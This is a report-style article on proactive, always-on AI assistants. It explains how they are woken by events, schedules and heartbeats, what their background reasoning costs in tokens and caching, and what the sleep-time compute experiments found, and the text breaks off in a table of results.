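# Always-on background reasoning in AI assistants and the limits on its token spending

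## What background reasoning is and how a model is billed for it

Background reasoning is computation that an AI model performs on a user's affairs without a current request from the user. For example, a manager has a budget meeting at nine in the morning. At two that morning, her assistant finds the meeting in her calendar, searches her mail for her last exchange with the people she invited, and writes half a page of notes, which she finds on her phone at breakfast. She had not asked for the notes or mentioned the meeting to the assistant.

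An ordinary chatbot could have written the same notes, but only after she had typed a message, because it computes nothing until then. OpenAI drew this contrast in *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* (2025), which announced a feature for overnight research. Using ChatGPT had until then "always meant coming to ask a question", OpenAI wrote, which left the next step to the user. Pulse worked each night from the user's past chats, saved memories and feedback, and delivered a set of short illustrated cards in the morning. If the user had connected a calendar, it might draft a sample meeting agenda or remind them to buy a birthday present. By late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had both announced assistants that also handle inboxes and errands (OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*; Anthropic's *Claude Duet*).

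### Ordered, scheduled and self-started work

People use the term "background agents" loosely for rather different arrangements. A programmer may tell a coding agent to repair some failing tests and then go home. The agent works for hours with nobody watching, but the programmer set the job, and it is done when the tests pass. With a scheduled task, the user writes an instruction once, such as to summarise the unread mail every weekday at seven, and a clock starts the work each time. In the budget meeting example, the system itself chose both the subject and when to work on it.

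This report is mainly about thinking that the system starts by itself, which is also the hardest of these arrangements to manage. Nobody has said what the result should look like, when it is good enough or what it is worth, so the system has to guess, and its spending has no natural end. Ordered and scheduled tasks are also relevant because they use nearly all the same machinery. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Building always-on agents* (2026), always-on agents run on the same core loop as other agents. The software around the loop is different, and it controls when the agent wakes, what it carries over between stretches of work, and how its results reach the user.

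The line between scheduled and self-started work is not sharp. In June 2026 OpenAI retired Pulse and moved its daily updates into scheduled tasks, having learned that proactive features are most useful when users can steer them. *ChatGPT Pulse*, OpenAI's help page on the change, suggests that users ask for "daily suggestions based on my past chats and emails" that they might find useful. This counts as a scheduled task because the user asked for it, but the model still decides every morning what to look into, which is most of what Pulse did. The original Pulse also required consent, since it worked only for users who had switched memory on and read mail and calendars only for those who had allowed it to. A system that "starts by itself" therefore normally acts under some standing permission, and systems differ in how much that permission settles in advance.

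Proactive assistants are older than language models. *The Design of a Proactive Personal Agent for Task Management* (Yorke-Smith, Saadati and colleagues, 2012) describes an assistant for desktop office work from SRI International, a research institute in California. The agent had a "meta-level" layer that reasoned about its own possible actions, identifying those that might help the user and determining when it was appropriate to perform them. The designers drew on a theory of proactivity, which described what users want, and a model of helpfulness. They compiled this knowledge into "assistance patterns" that the agent applied to its beliefs about the user's activities and the state of the world. An agent built this way can help only where one of its patterns fits. A language model can find something to prepare from a calendar entry that no designer foresaw, but someone has to pay each time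 it reads one.

### Tokens, context and prices

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one, and providers charge by the token. The number of tokens depends on the model as well as the text. For example, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*, the small model Claude Haiku 5.5 splits the same text into more tokens than its predecessor did, so a lower price per token does not reduce the bill by quite as much as it seems to.

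A model's context is everything it is given to read for one request, including standing instructions, documents, the conversation so far and search results. Each model has a context window, which OpenAI defines as the maximum number of tokens in a single request, counting input, output and reasoning. Several of Anthropic's current models have a window of a million tokens. An assistant could therefore include months of someone's mail in one request, though whether it should depends largely on the price.

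Providers charge separately for the input a model reads and the output it writes. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* lists these prices as of December 2026, in dollars per million tokens. The two columns on the right concern the reuse of earlier processing.

| Model | Input | Output | Writing to the cache (5 minutes) | Reading from the cache |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 8.00 | 40.00 | 10.00 | 0.20 |
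| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.00 | 20.00 | 5.00 | 0.20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2.00 | 10.00 | 2.50 | 0.10 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, prompts up to 100,000 tokens | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.01 |

An output token costs five times as much as an input token on all four models. Fable 5.2 costs eighty times as much as Haiku 5.5 on short prompts, but Haiku's prices rise fivefold on longer ones.

Much of a model's output never reaches the user, because current models write out their reasoning before they answer. Providers bill these reasoning tokens at the output rate. In an example from Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers whose software sends requests to Claude, the model is asked a multiple-choice question about the Latin word for ant and told to reply with only the letter. It replies with the letter C, and Anthropic bills 32 output tokens. In the sample bill in OpenAI's *Reasoning models*,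 which is for a longer answer, 1,024 of 1,186 output tokens were reasoning. OpenAI expects a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens per request, depending on the difficulty of the problem. A request can use its whole output allowance on reasoning and return no visible text, and the customer still pays. If it runs overnight with nobody waiting for the answer, the failure may show up only on the invoice.

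Researchers use "test-time compute" for reasoning a model does after a question arrives, and "sleep-time compute" for work it does on a context before any question about it. Providers charge the same price per reasoning token for both.

### The agent loop

A model writes one response to each request. To look things up or change anything, it needs tools, such as a mail search or a file editor, and software to run them. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes this cycle. The software sends the model a prompt, along with the standing instructions, a description of each tool and the conversation so far. The model responds with text, a request to use one or more tools, or both. The software runs the tools, adds the results to the context and sends all of it back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model responds without requesting a tool.

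Anthropic's worked example is a request to fix the failing tests in one file. On the first turn, the model runs the tests, and three fail. On the second, it reads the faulty file and the test file. On the third, it edits the code and reruns the tests, which all pass. On the fourth, it reports the fix in one sentence, and the loop ends. The manager's assistant would follow the same loop, moving from calendar to mail to notes, except that a program wrote its opening prompt.

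Nothing drops out of the context between turns. The test results from the first turn are still there on the fourth, and the model has read them each time. Input therefore grows much faster than one would guess from the amount of new material. If the opening context is P tokens long and each turn adds d tokens, then over n turns the model reads

nP + d × n(n − 1)/2

tokens in all. With an opening context of 10,000 tokens, 2,000 more per turn and ten turns, the last request contains 28,000 tokens, but the model has read 190,000 by then. Real turns are less even than this. Anthropic notes that a large file or a talkative command can add thousands of tokens in one turn.

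When the context window is nearly full, Anthropic's software replaces the older part of the conversation with a summary. The summary may leave out specific instructions from early in the conversation, such as a user's rule that the assistant must never write to clients directly. Anthropic advises developers to put lasting rules in a separate file, which the software adds to every request.

### No process between requests

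Once the model behind an always-on assistant has written the last token of an answer, it does no further work for that user until another request arrives. By default, the new request carries over nothing from earlier ones. OpenAI describes each request for text as "independent and stateless", and Anthropic tells developers to send the full conversation history every time. A chat seems continuous to the user because software stores the transcript and sends it to the model with each new message.

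As Anthropic describes it, an always-on agent seems to the user to be always running, but it is idle most of the time and uses no tokens while idle. An event wakes the agent, which does its task, saves a record of what happened, and goes idle again. Anthropic calls one such stretch of work a run. Each run takes place within a session, which is the transcript of messages and tool calls.

Each background thought is a new request that someone has to pay for, and it must include the context again. Before the assistant can consider whether tomorrow's meeting calls for notes, the software must send it information about who the manager is, what it may do on her behalf, which tools it has and what it learned on earlier nights. The provider charges for reading this context and for the reasoning that follows, even if the model concludes that nothing needs doing.

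Providers have begun to store conversations on their own servers so developers have to resend less text, but the benefit is limited. A developer using OpenAI's interface can refer to an earlier response by its identifier instead of resending the old text, but OpenAI still bills all the earlier input tokens in the chain as input again. Anthropic introduced a similar beta feature, message threads, in November 2026. Anthropic's servers keep the conversation and the developer's software sends only the new messages, so requests are smaller and answers start sooner. A thread expires five minutes after its last request, so an assistant that starts reasoning at two in the morning cannot continue a thread from the evening.

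Prompt caching reduces the price of rereading the same context. The provider stores its processing of the opening part of a context and reuses it at a discount if the next request begins with exactly the same text. On Claude Opus 5.5, a context of 100,000 tokens costs 40 cents to read without caching. Writing it to the cache costs 50 cents, and each later reading costs 2 cents.

A request can reuse cached text only if it matches that text exactly from the beginning. Anthropic's system puts the tool descriptions first, then the standing instructions, then the messages, and a change at any point invalidates the cache for everything after it. Anthropic warns that developers commonly make the mistake of marking the end of the reusable part on a block that contains the current time. Because the time differs on every request, the system finds no match, and the customer repeatedly pays the higher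 price for writing to the cache without ever getting the lower price for reading from it. Placing the mark before the part that changes fixes this. An assistant that wakes on a schedule could easily have this problem, since the current time is one of the first things it needs.

The cache also expires after five minutes by default, though each use renews it. The five minutes run from the start of a request, so if the model takes four minutes to answer, the next request must begin within about one minute. Developers can choose a one-hour lifetime instead, but writing to the cache then costs twice the normal input price. Within a run, where one turn usually follows another in seconds, caching removes most of the cost of rereading. Between runs, it helps only if the assistant wakes before the cache expires. An assistant that wakes every half hour therefore needs the one-hour cache, and for one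 that wakes once a night, the opening context is billed in full each time.

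## What wakes the assistant: events, timers and heartbeats

A model does nothing between requests, so software outside it has to start each background task. This software is usually an ordinary program that costs little to run and uses no tokens. It waits for an event, such as a new email, a certain time of day or a message from another program, and then sends the model its first request.

### One run, step by step

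A run of the kind Anthropic describes might begin at 11:20 on the evening before the budget meeting, when a colleague emails the manager to say that he cannot come at nine. The mail service notifies the assistant's software, and that notification is the event. The software starts a session and assembles the context from the standing instructions, the tool descriptions, its notes from earlier nights and the new email. In the agent loop, the model checks the invitees' calendars, finds that everyone is free at ten, and drafts a message proposing the change. The software saves the draft and a note that the colleague cannot make nine, and the agent goes idle.

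Cloudflare, which hosts agents for developers, unloads an idle agent from memory after one to two minutes. According to its guide *Long-running agents*, the agent's saved state, database and schedules survive, but variables in memory, running timers and unanswered requests to other services are lost. The agent therefore has to save anything it will need later. In return, the developer pays for no computing while the agent is idle. If 10,000 agents are each active 1% of the time, only about 100 are running at any moment.

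A task that has to wait for something is harder to handle, because the agent may go idle for twenty minutes or a day, and the model's earlier reasoning is gone by the time the result arrives and wakes it. Cloudflare describes three ways to resume the task. The software can send the model the whole conversation again, which is simple but means paying for the model to read all of it. It can save a short note before the agent goes idle, recording what the agent was waiting for and what to do if the job succeeds or fails. Or the agent can keep a written plan, so that the model reads that it is on step three of seven and that this step's result has just arrived. Cloudflare considers the plan the most robust choice for agents that run for weeks.

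### The event inbox

Anthropic warns of two failures that can occur when a mail service or a clock starts an agent's runs directly. Two events that arrive together can start competing runs, and a crash can lose an event. For example, a second colleague might write at 11:20 to ask for an hour of the manager's time. Two runs would then read the same calendar, find ten o'clock free, and each offer it to a different person. Or the assistant's software might crash just after the mail service notifies it of the colleague's message. Having already delivered the notification, the service may not send it again, and the message would then go unread until morning.

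Anthropic recommends putting an event inbox between the sources and the agent. The simplest version has a durable list of events, usually a database table; a handler, usually a web address, that writes incoming events to the list; and a worker, usually a background service, that reads the list and starts the runs. Because the handler only records events, it can accept one within moments, even while the agent is busy. The inbox prevents competing runs only if the worker handles one event at a time for each user, or at least for each calendar or mailbox that two runs might change.

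The inbox also records each event's status, so that after a crash the worker can find the events it had not finished. This means the worker may handle the same event twice. Many services also resend a notification when they receive no confirmation. The inbox therefore has to recognise duplicates, or the colleague gets two replies. Cloudflare's platform does this with an "idempotency key", an identifier that stays the same each time a service resends a notification, so the agent accepts the job only once.

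A run can also fail halfway through, for example after sending one message but before sending the next, and removing duplicates does not help with this. Cloudflare lets the developer save checkpoints before expensive steps and resume from the last one. It does not replay the work automatically, so the developer has to decide how the run should recover. For an assistant that writes to people, the safest approach is often to check what it has already sent.

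### Webhooks and schedules

A webhook is a message that one program sends to another's web address as soon as something happens. It lets an assistant respond within seconds without checking repeatedly. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026), Plus and Pro subscribers have been able since August 2026 to set ChatGPT tasks that start when a Gmail message arrives, someone posts in a Slack channel, or a pull request (a proposed change to a program's code) changes on GitHub. One of OpenAI's examples is a task that summarises the email announcing that registration has opened.

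The trigger in that example is also wasteful, because it fires on any new message when the user is waiting for only one. Unless ordinary software filters the mail first, the model has to read every newsletter to check whether it is the announcement. Webhooks also miss anything that produces no message, such as a colleague never answering the proposal to meet at ten. They also miss activity in apps that offer no webhook and in Slack channels to which the user forgot to add ChatGPT.

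Timers cover these gaps by triggering an event at a set time. They have to be kept in durable storage, since a countdown in the agent's memory disappears when the platform unloads the agent. Cloudflare keeps schedules in the agent's database and uses them to set a platform alarm, which wakes the agent. Restarts can create duplicate timers. Cloudflare's sample agent schedules a daily nine o'clock check each time it starts, with an option that prevents a second copy if the check already exists.

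Developers often call a recurring schedule a cron schedule, after the Unix program that introduced the notation. It suits work whose timing and content the user can specify in advance. Nous Research's *Automate Anything with Cron*, a guide to the company's Hermes agent, warns that scheduled runs begin in a fresh session with no memory of the current chat. So the instruction must contain everything the model needs. If the manager mentioned over lunch that she was dreading a question about travel costs, a scheduled run that prepares her notes will not use that remark unless the software stored it somewhere the run looks.

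An assistant on a schedule doesn't notice an event until its next run. A run at two in the morning catches the colleague's email from 11:20, but a cancellation at seven has to wait until the following night. Wasted runs are easy to predict, since a daily schedule can waste at most one a day. Hermes reduces the model's work in each run by letting the user attach a script. For example, the script can fetch a web page and compare it with the previous version, so the model only has to judge whether the difference matters.

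### Heartbeats

A heartbeat is a timer with no particular task attached. Campbell, in *How I Added an Agentic Heartbeat to Claude Code Using Built-in Tools*, reduces it to a timer, a state file and a decision step. When the timer fires, the model reads the state file, which describes the current situation, and decides whether to act. A scheduled run, by contrast, starts with an instruction, such as to summarise the mail.

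OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people run on their own computers and reach through chat apps, has made this design well known. By default, OpenClaw sends the model a heartbeat prompt every 30 minutes, with instructions to read a checklist called HEARTBEAT.md, follow it strictly, and not repeat tasks from earlier chats. The sample checklist includes quickly checking the user's inboxes for anything urgent and, in the daytime, checking in briefly if nothing else is pending. If nothing needs attention, the model replies HEARTBEAT_OK, and the software discards the reply before the user sees it.

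The software also discards up to 300 characters of other text that come with this code. If a model wrote HEARTBEAT_OK and then added a one-sentence warning, the warning would be discarded too. OpenClaw tells users that alerts must leave the code out. Heartbeats also send no messages to any chat app until the user chooses a destination in the delivery settings, though they still run and use tokens.

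OpenClaw avoids some pointless runs without calling the model. If the checklist exists but is empty, the software skips the heartbeat. Users can also give each item its own interval, such as 30 minutes for the inbox and two hours for the calendar. The software then includes only the items that are due, and makes no request if none are. Users can restrict heartbeats to certain hours, but setting the same start and end time turns them off entirely. OpenClaw comes closest to starting its own thinking when the checklist file is missing, because the heartbeat still runs and the model decides what to do.

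Heartbeats are less punctual than schedules because the software postpones them when the agent is busy, but they normally run in the main session, where the model can read the conversation with the user. OpenClaw therefore recommends schedules for precise timing or isolated work, and heartbeats for work that benefits from the full session and needs only approximate timing. Users can also run heartbeats in a fresh session, which is much cheaper but leaves the model without the earlier conversation.

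If heartbeats are T hours apart, the agent wakes 24/T times a day and notices a new development after T/2 hours on average, so halving the delay doubles the number of runs. To compare the triggers, assume that the manager receives 80 emails a day, spread evenly over 24 hours, and that four of them need something from the assistant.

| Trigger | Runs a day | Runs that find nothing | Average delay |
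|---|---|---|---|
| Webhook on every email | 80 | 76 | Seconds |
| Schedule, once a night | 1 | Rarely any | 12 hours |
| Heartbeat every 30 minutes | 48 | At least 44 | 15 minutes |
| Heartbeat every 5 minutes | 288 | At least 284 | 2.5 minutes |

On these assumptions, the webhook starts more runs than the half-hourly heartbeat, although developers often recommend webhooks as the economical choice. With ten emails a day instead of 80, the webhook would start ten runs and the heartbeat still 48. A webhook's wasted runs depend on the amount of irrelevant traffic, while a heartbeat's depend mostly on the interval. Webhooks therefore suit a quiet mailbox, but a filter or a timer is better for a noisy one.

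### Wake-ups that the agent sets for itself

An agent can also set its own next wake-up. If a colleague promises to confirm by noon, the agent can check again shortly after noon, whereas nightly schedules and heartbeats don't adjust to such deadlines. In principle, this method wastes the fewest runs, but if the agent doesn't set its next wake-up, it stops running without warning.

*Building Autonomous Agent Infrastructure* (2026) is a developer's account of an agent on a one-minute loop. The agent was supposed to enter each follow-up task in a calendar, which would wake it at the right time. Three times in one week, it planned the tasks but didn't create the calendar entries, until the person working with it complained by email. One developer's experience can't show how often this happens, but the step was easy to miss because it came at the end of every job, when the job already looked finished.

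In Cloudflare's examples, ordinary code checks whether a job is finished. When the sample agent orders a video from a service that cannot send a webhook, a program checks on the job after one minute, then at intervals that grow to ten minutes at most. If the video takes 20 minutes, the seventh check, at 22 minutes, finds it finished. The six earlier checks cost almost nothing because they don't call a model. If the service supports webhooks, the agent includes its own address with the order and goes idle, so it wakes only once.

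Code can also break the chain. Cloudflare's sample code for working through a plan schedules the next step only when the current one succeeds. If a step fails, the code marks the failure and schedules nothing, so the plan stalls until something else wakes the agent. The same sample agent has a daily check for overdue tasks, which could catch this. An infrequent, regular timer like this is a sensible backstop for any agent that sets its own wake-ups.

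### Google Labs' three types

Google Labs' *The future of agentic coding is focus* sorts coding assistants into three types. Type I assistants are reactive. A code-completion tool, for example, does nothing until the programmer types. Type II assistants are proactive. Google Labs says agents reached this stage when developers connected them to a "heartbeat", meaning a cron job or a webhook, and it counts OpenClaw, Hermes and its own coding agent Jules as Type II. Type III assistants would be situationally aware. They would follow live data from the product, such as error logs and user actions, as well as the programmer's priorities and state of work, and would deliberately choose when to stay silent.

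Type II agents differ from Type I in what starts their work, while Type III agents differ from Type II mostly in what they know and how well they judge once awake. Google Labs describes a proactive agent as "always evaluating context", but a Type III agent built on a language model would still need a timer or an event to start each evaluation. It would probably need many more of these triggers than a Type II agent, since live data from a busy product arrives continuously. Google Labs presents Type III as still being built, and all the released products below wake the way Type II agents do.

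### Products and their dates

Anthropic says always-on agents have come back in 2026 because newer models are better at judging what a user wants and when to check in, and because long tasks have become cheaper. Typical workloads are about 40% cheaper on Claude Opus 5.5 than on its predecessor, Opus 5, and on one benchmark of long coding tasks the cost of each solved task fell by 78%. Anthropic sells such models, so it has an interest in this explanation, but the number of releases is not in doubt.

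| Product | What wakes it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Pulse | A nightly timer | Launched September 2025; replaced in summer 2026 |
| ChatGPT scheduled tasks | Clock times; events in Gmail, Slack and GitHub | New version June 2026; events added in August |
| Gemini Spark, now Tasks | Clock times and events | Launched May 2026; free version November 2026 |
| Claude Managed Agents | A cron schedule, or a command from the developer | Schedules in public beta since June 2026 |
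| OpenClaw | Heartbeats, schedules and webhooks | Released |

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Pulse in September 2025 (Chiang Rai Times, *OpenAI's Introduces ChatGPT Pulse*, 2025). The following June, it gave users 14 days' notice that scheduled tasks would replace Pulse, according to *OpenAI为ChatGPT推出全新定时任务功能，今日起逐步推送* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. The new tasks run at most once an hour, and OpenAI may pause those left unattended for a long time. Some monitor a subject by searching the web or reading connected apps, and notify the user only when there is something worth reporting. These work much like a heartbeat, except that the user chooses what to watch.

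Google released Gemini Spark in the United States in May 2026, at first to subscribers of its most expensive plan. According to 9to5Google's *Gemini Spark rolls out to Google AI Ultra in the US*, a schedule in Spark can fire at a set time or in response to an event. For example, a delayed flight can prompt the agent to propose a new itinerary. Spark could run up to 15 tasks at once and skipped any schedule that came due while 15 were running, so a user with many long tasks could miss a scheduled alert.

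In October, Google dropped the Spark name from the app's interface, moved the agent to a "Task" button on the home screen and added a list of scheduled work (Kerns, *Assigning tasks to Gemini just got a little easier*, 2026). On 18 November, Google renamed the agent Tasks and made it free in six countries, including the United States, Japan and India (Europa Press, *El agente Gemini Spark de Google ahora se llama 'Tasks'*, 2026). Europa Press presents it as an alternative to Anthropic's Claude Duet, OpenAI's dots and Meta's Muse. OpenAI had introduced dots in September as agents for "ongoing responsibilities" (*DevDay 2026 Recap*, 2026).

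Anthropic's Managed Agents is a service that hosts agents for developers. Tech Times' *Claude Managed Agents Add Cron Schedules and Credential Vaults* (2026) dates the public beta of scheduled runs to 9 June. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* says that each scheduled run starts a new session, and that developers can pause a schedule or start an extra run by hand. One customer, Actively AI, uses schedules to refresh the answers in its search system, where other companies' sales teams can ask questions such as which accounts to contact today. HatchWorks, a consultancy, describes two other Anthropic releases from 2026 for individual users: scheduled tasks in Claude Cowork, which run hourly, daily or weekly, and Routines in the coding tool Claude Code, which can start on a schedule, a webhook or a GitHub event.

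Some makers have reduced the assistant's freedom to choose what to bring up. OpenClaw had an experimental feature that extracted follow-ups from conversations and raised them during later heartbeats. If the manager had said she ought to ring the auditor, the assistant might have reminded her without being asked. OpenClaw's *Quick decision guide* says that version 2026.8.1 removed the feature and deleted the stored follow-ups, and that users who want reminders should create an explicit automation instead. The heartbeat remains, now as one job in OpenClaw's general scheduler. OpenAI made a smaller reduction when it retired Pulse, since ChatGPT users can still schedule open-ended suggestions.

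## Working through the context before the question arrives

An always-on assistant can work on the material it already has before anyone asks a question. Before a budget meeting, that material might include last year's figures, this year's figures and a long email thread about the difference. The model can compare the figures and look in the thread for the reason travel is over budget before a manager asks about it. Lin, Snell and colleagues (2025) named this kind of preparation in *Sleep-time Compute* and measured how much it helped on maths and programming tasks. They worked at Letta, a company that builds agents with long-term memory, and at the University of California, Berkeley.

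Their method splits what the model reads into a context c, which exists before the user types anything, and a question q, which comes later. In ordinary test-time compute, the model receives both together and reasons with a budget of B tokens to reach an answer a:

T_B(q, c) → a

Sleep-time compute has two steps. First, the model receives only the context and writes an enriched version of it, c′:

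S(c) → c′

When the question arrives, the model answers it from the enriched version, with a smaller budget b:

T_b(q, c′) → a

S can be any way of spending tokens on the context. For the competition problems in their tests, Lin and colleagues prompted the model to draw as many inferences as it could, predict how the rest of the problem might go, and compute results that could help later. The model could call a tool up to ten times to save its conclusions, and each call replaced its old notes with new ones.

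The notes are ordinary text, so a person can read them and a different model can use them. Letta's announcement of the method, *Sleep-time Compute* (2025), recommends a larger model for the background work, since nobody is waiting for it, and a small, fast one for talking to the user.

Preparation shortens the user's wait because the model has less left to work out. It can also save tokens when several questions concern the same context. Without preparation, the model may go through the travel figures again for each question, whereas the prepared context c′ already contains the comparison.

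The idea is older than language models. *Clarify, Then Focus* (2026), a paper on analysing conversations, describes a system that Fleischman and colleagues built in 2003. It extracted about two million facts from 15 gigabytes of newspaper text and used them to answer "Who is" questions. It was about a thousand times faster than a system that searched the web and answered 25% more questions correctly, but it stored only one type of fact. All such methods select what to keep in advance, including sleep-time compute, which replaces c with c′. If the notes on the email thread leave out a hotel invoice, the model can't answer a question about it without rereading the original emails.

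### Splitting a maths problem

To test the method, Lin and colleagues needed tasks in which some of the material comes before the question, so they split existing maths problems, usually before the last sentence. Snell's doctoral dissertation, *Moving Computation From Pretraining to Test-time* (2026), gives an example. A juggler has 800 balls. A quarter of them are tennis balls, half of the tennis balls are indigo, and a tenth of the indigo tennis balls are marked. The model gets this as context and only later sees the question, which is how many marked indigo tennis balls there are.

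During sleep time, the model can work out that there are 200 tennis balls, that 100 of them are indigo, and that 10 of the indigo ones are marked. When the question comes, the model only has to look up the answer.

On harder problems, the model usually still has some work to do after the question arrives. In one competition problem, Alice and Bob take turns removing one or four counters from a pile of n. Alice goes first, and whoever takes the last counter wins. From this context, the model can work out that Bob can force a win exactly when n leaves a remainder of 0 or 2 when divided by 5. The question then asks how many values of n up to 2024 let Bob win. The model could not have known the limit of 2024 in advance, but now it only has to count the values, which gives 809.

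The researchers split 7,500 school word problems in this way to make a dataset called Stateful GSM-Symbolic, and tested GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o on it. Stateful AIME contains 60 problems from the 2024 and 2025 rounds of AIME, an American mathematics competition. They used it to test four models that reason before answering: OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. They chose models that did poorly on each dataset with little reasoning and better with more, so there was room for preparation to help.

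The researchers also tested whether models could simply guess the question, since the last sentence of a maths problem often asks for the quantity that the rest leads up to. They gave models only the context and told them to answer whatever question seemed most likely. The models did much worse than with sleep-time compute, so the questions were not trivial to guess. They were still probably easier to anticipate than most of what a manager might ask about a month of email.

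### What more preparation achieved

Lin and colleagues varied how much reasoning the models could do after seeing the question. For the two GPT-4o models, they wrote five prompts, with instructions ranging from answering in one sentence to explaining and double-checking each step. For the reasoning models, they mostly used the providers' own settings. They then compared accuracy with the number of test-time tokens.

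On both datasets, the models reached the same accuracy with about one-fifth as many test-time tokens when they had prepared, not counting the tokens used for preparation. The advantage was greatest at small budgets, where the unprepared model had to answer with almost no reasoning, while the prepared model could use the reasoning it had already written. The result therefore shows that reasoning written before the question can replace much of the reasoning written after it, but not that the model needs less reasoning in total.

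At the largest budgets, ordinary reasoning did slightly better than preparation on the word problems. The researchers suggest that the prepared notes contained distracting material, since the model wrote them without knowing what it would need. On the competition problems, preparation clearly helped three of the four models but made little difference to o1.

"Sleep-time Compute" also compares preparation with making several attempts at each question and counting it as solved if any attempt is right. This measure favours repeated attempts, because in real use nobody tells the system which attempt is correct. Preparation still generally did better for the same number of test-time tokens.

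Next, the researchers increased the amount of preparation. On the word problems, the model wrote one, two, five or ten separate drafts of c′ and then read all of them when the question came. Accuracy rose by up to 13% at a similar test-time budget, with the largest gains for GPT-4o on the harder problems. But five drafts were generally better than ten. On the competition problems, they raised the reasoning effort of o1 and o3-mini during preparation, and accuracy rose by up to 18%. An assistant with a whole night to prepare could easily write more than is useful, and it would then have to read all of it before answering.

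### Predictable questions and a programming test

Preparation should help most when the context makes the question easy to foresee. To test this, Lin and colleagues used another model, Llama 2 70B, to estimate how probable each question was given its context. They sorted the word problems into five groups by this estimate and compared GPT-4o-mini with and without preparation at the smallest test-time budget. The advantage of preparation grew as the questions became more predictable.

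One of the most predictable questions concerns a man who can harvest a field of grapes once a year. The context gives the size of the field and the number of grapes per unit of area, and the question is how many grapes he can harvest in two years. One of the least predictable concerns two people who have 199 minutes to walk to a grocery store. The 48 minutes they have already wasted getting coffee appear only in the question.

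The researchers point out that the predictable questions were also much simpler. Some of the extra gain may therefore come from simplicity, since a model that must answer in one sentence can use its notes more readily when only one step remains. The experiment does not separate the effect of simplicity from that of predictability.

The same researchers also tried a more realistic task, adding features to software. They collected 33 pull requests, each changing at least three files, from two open-source projects. Before Claude 3.7 Sonnet saw the feature it had to add, it read related pull requests, explored the code and summarised what it had learned. In the comparison condition, it didn't receive the related pull requests until it was given the task.

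At small budgets, preparation cut the test-time tokens needed by a factor of up to about 1.5, a much smaller reduction than on the maths problems. At large budgets, the agent did better without preparation. The researchers suggest that the prepared agent had looked at more files and so tended to edit more of them, including some it should have left alone.

This test has two weaknesses as evidence about background work. The researchers scored the agent by whether it edited the same files as the human programmer, which doesn't show whether the new feature worked. They also chose the agent's preparatory reading by grouping similar pull requests, so the material matched a task the agent had not yet seen. An assistant working overnight has to decide what to read, usually [from the user's habits and history](#predicting) if it has them.

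### When preparation pays for itself

Whether preparation saves money depends on how many questions follow. Let S now stand for the number of tokens the model spends beforehand, n for the number of questions, and t for the price of a test-time token relative to a sleep-time token. Without preparation, n questions cost n × t × B. With preparation, they cost S + n × t × b. Preparation is cheaper when

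n > S / (t(B − b))

Suppose the model spends 10,000 tokens on preparation, which reduces the reasoning per question from 2,000 tokens to 400. Each question then saves 1,600 test-time tokens. If test-time tokens cost ten times as much as sleep-time tokens, the threshold is 0.625 questions, so one question is enough. If both cost the same, the threshold is 6.25, so seven questions are needed. The table gives the total costs, in units of one sleep-time token.

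| Questions | Unprepared, t = 10 | Prepared, t = 10 | Unprepared, t = 1 | Prepared, t = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 20,000 | 14,000 | 2,000 | 10,400 |
| 6 | 120,000 | 34,000 | 12,000 | 12,400 |
| 7 | 140,000 | 38,000 | 14,000 | 12,800 |
| 10 | 200,000 | 50,000 | 20,000 | 14,000 |

Lin and colleagues assumed that tokens generated after the question arrives cost ten times as much as those generated beforehand, because computing set up for fast responses can be roughly that much more expensive. To test the effect of asking several questions about the same context, they had o3-mini write about ten more for each of 1,595 contexts. With ten questions per context, the average cost per question was up to 2.5 times lower than in their single-query baseline. Preparation was less favourable with fewer questions.

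A ratio of ten might be realistic for a company that runs its own hardware and has spare capacity at night. For a developer who pays a provider's standard rates, t is 1, or somewhat more if the provider discounts work that can wait. Letta's advice to prepare with a larger model pushes t below 1. If Claude Opus 5.5 prepares the notes and Claude Haiku 5.5 answers from them, an output token costs forty times as much during preparation as afterwards, at Haiku's price for short prompts. With the same token counts, preparation would need more than 250 questions to pay for itself. The larger model's notes might still be worth having if they contain things Haiku would have missed.

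If no question comes, the preparation is wasted, whatever the price ratio. An assistant that prepares many contexts can apply the same formula to the average number of questions per context. Suppose it prepares for ten meetings, and the manager asks seven questions about each of three meetings and none about the rest. The average is 2.1 questions per meeting, well below the threshold of 6.25 at equal prices. Preparation and answers together would use 108,400 tokens, compared with 42,000 without preparation, even though preparing saved tokens for each of the three meetings she asked about.

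The same arithmetic applies to other systems that prepare material in advance. *H²MT* (2026), which describes a memory system for long documents, defines the average work per question as the one-time preparation work divided by the number of questions, plus the average work of answering. In tests of *PEARL* (2026), a system for finding related tables in a database, preparation had saved as much work as it took after 22–35% of the queries. Most of the benefit came from a small share of the prepared links between tables, so the paper suggests preparing only the links likely to save at least as much work as they take, and working out the rest when needed. An assistant could similarly prepare for the budget meeting but not for the weekly catch-up.

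The formula counts only reasoning tokens and assumes that the answers are equally good with or without preparation. It leaves out the cost of reading the context, the cost of preparing again if a colleague sends corrected figures, and the value of the user's time. At Opus 5.5's output price, the illustrative preparation and one answer cost 20.8 cents, compared with 4 cents for answering without preparation. If the model writes 100 tokens a second, the extra 16.8 cents saves the manager 16 seconds. Some users would pay that, especially in a live meeting, but they would also have to pay for the model to prepare for questions they never ask.

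### Tests on newer models

The models in the 2025 experiments are now old, and no one seems to have directly repeated the experiments on current ones. Snell restated the original results in May 2026 without adding newer models, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, repeated the same figures. Two other 2026 studies tested related methods on newer models, with mixed results.

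In *IdleSpec* (2026), researchers at KAIST, Amazon and Together AI tested sleep-time compute on agents waiting for a tool, such as a web search, to return its result. The user has already made a request, but the model still has to prepare for information it hasn't seen. The researchers compared sleep-time compute with doing nothing during the wait and with their own method, which drafts possible next steps. The table shows average accuracy on GAIA, a set of tasks for general assistants, and FRAMES, a set of questions that require several searches.

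| Model | No idle work | Sleep-time compute | Drafting next steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 30.9% | 31.0% | 35.5% |
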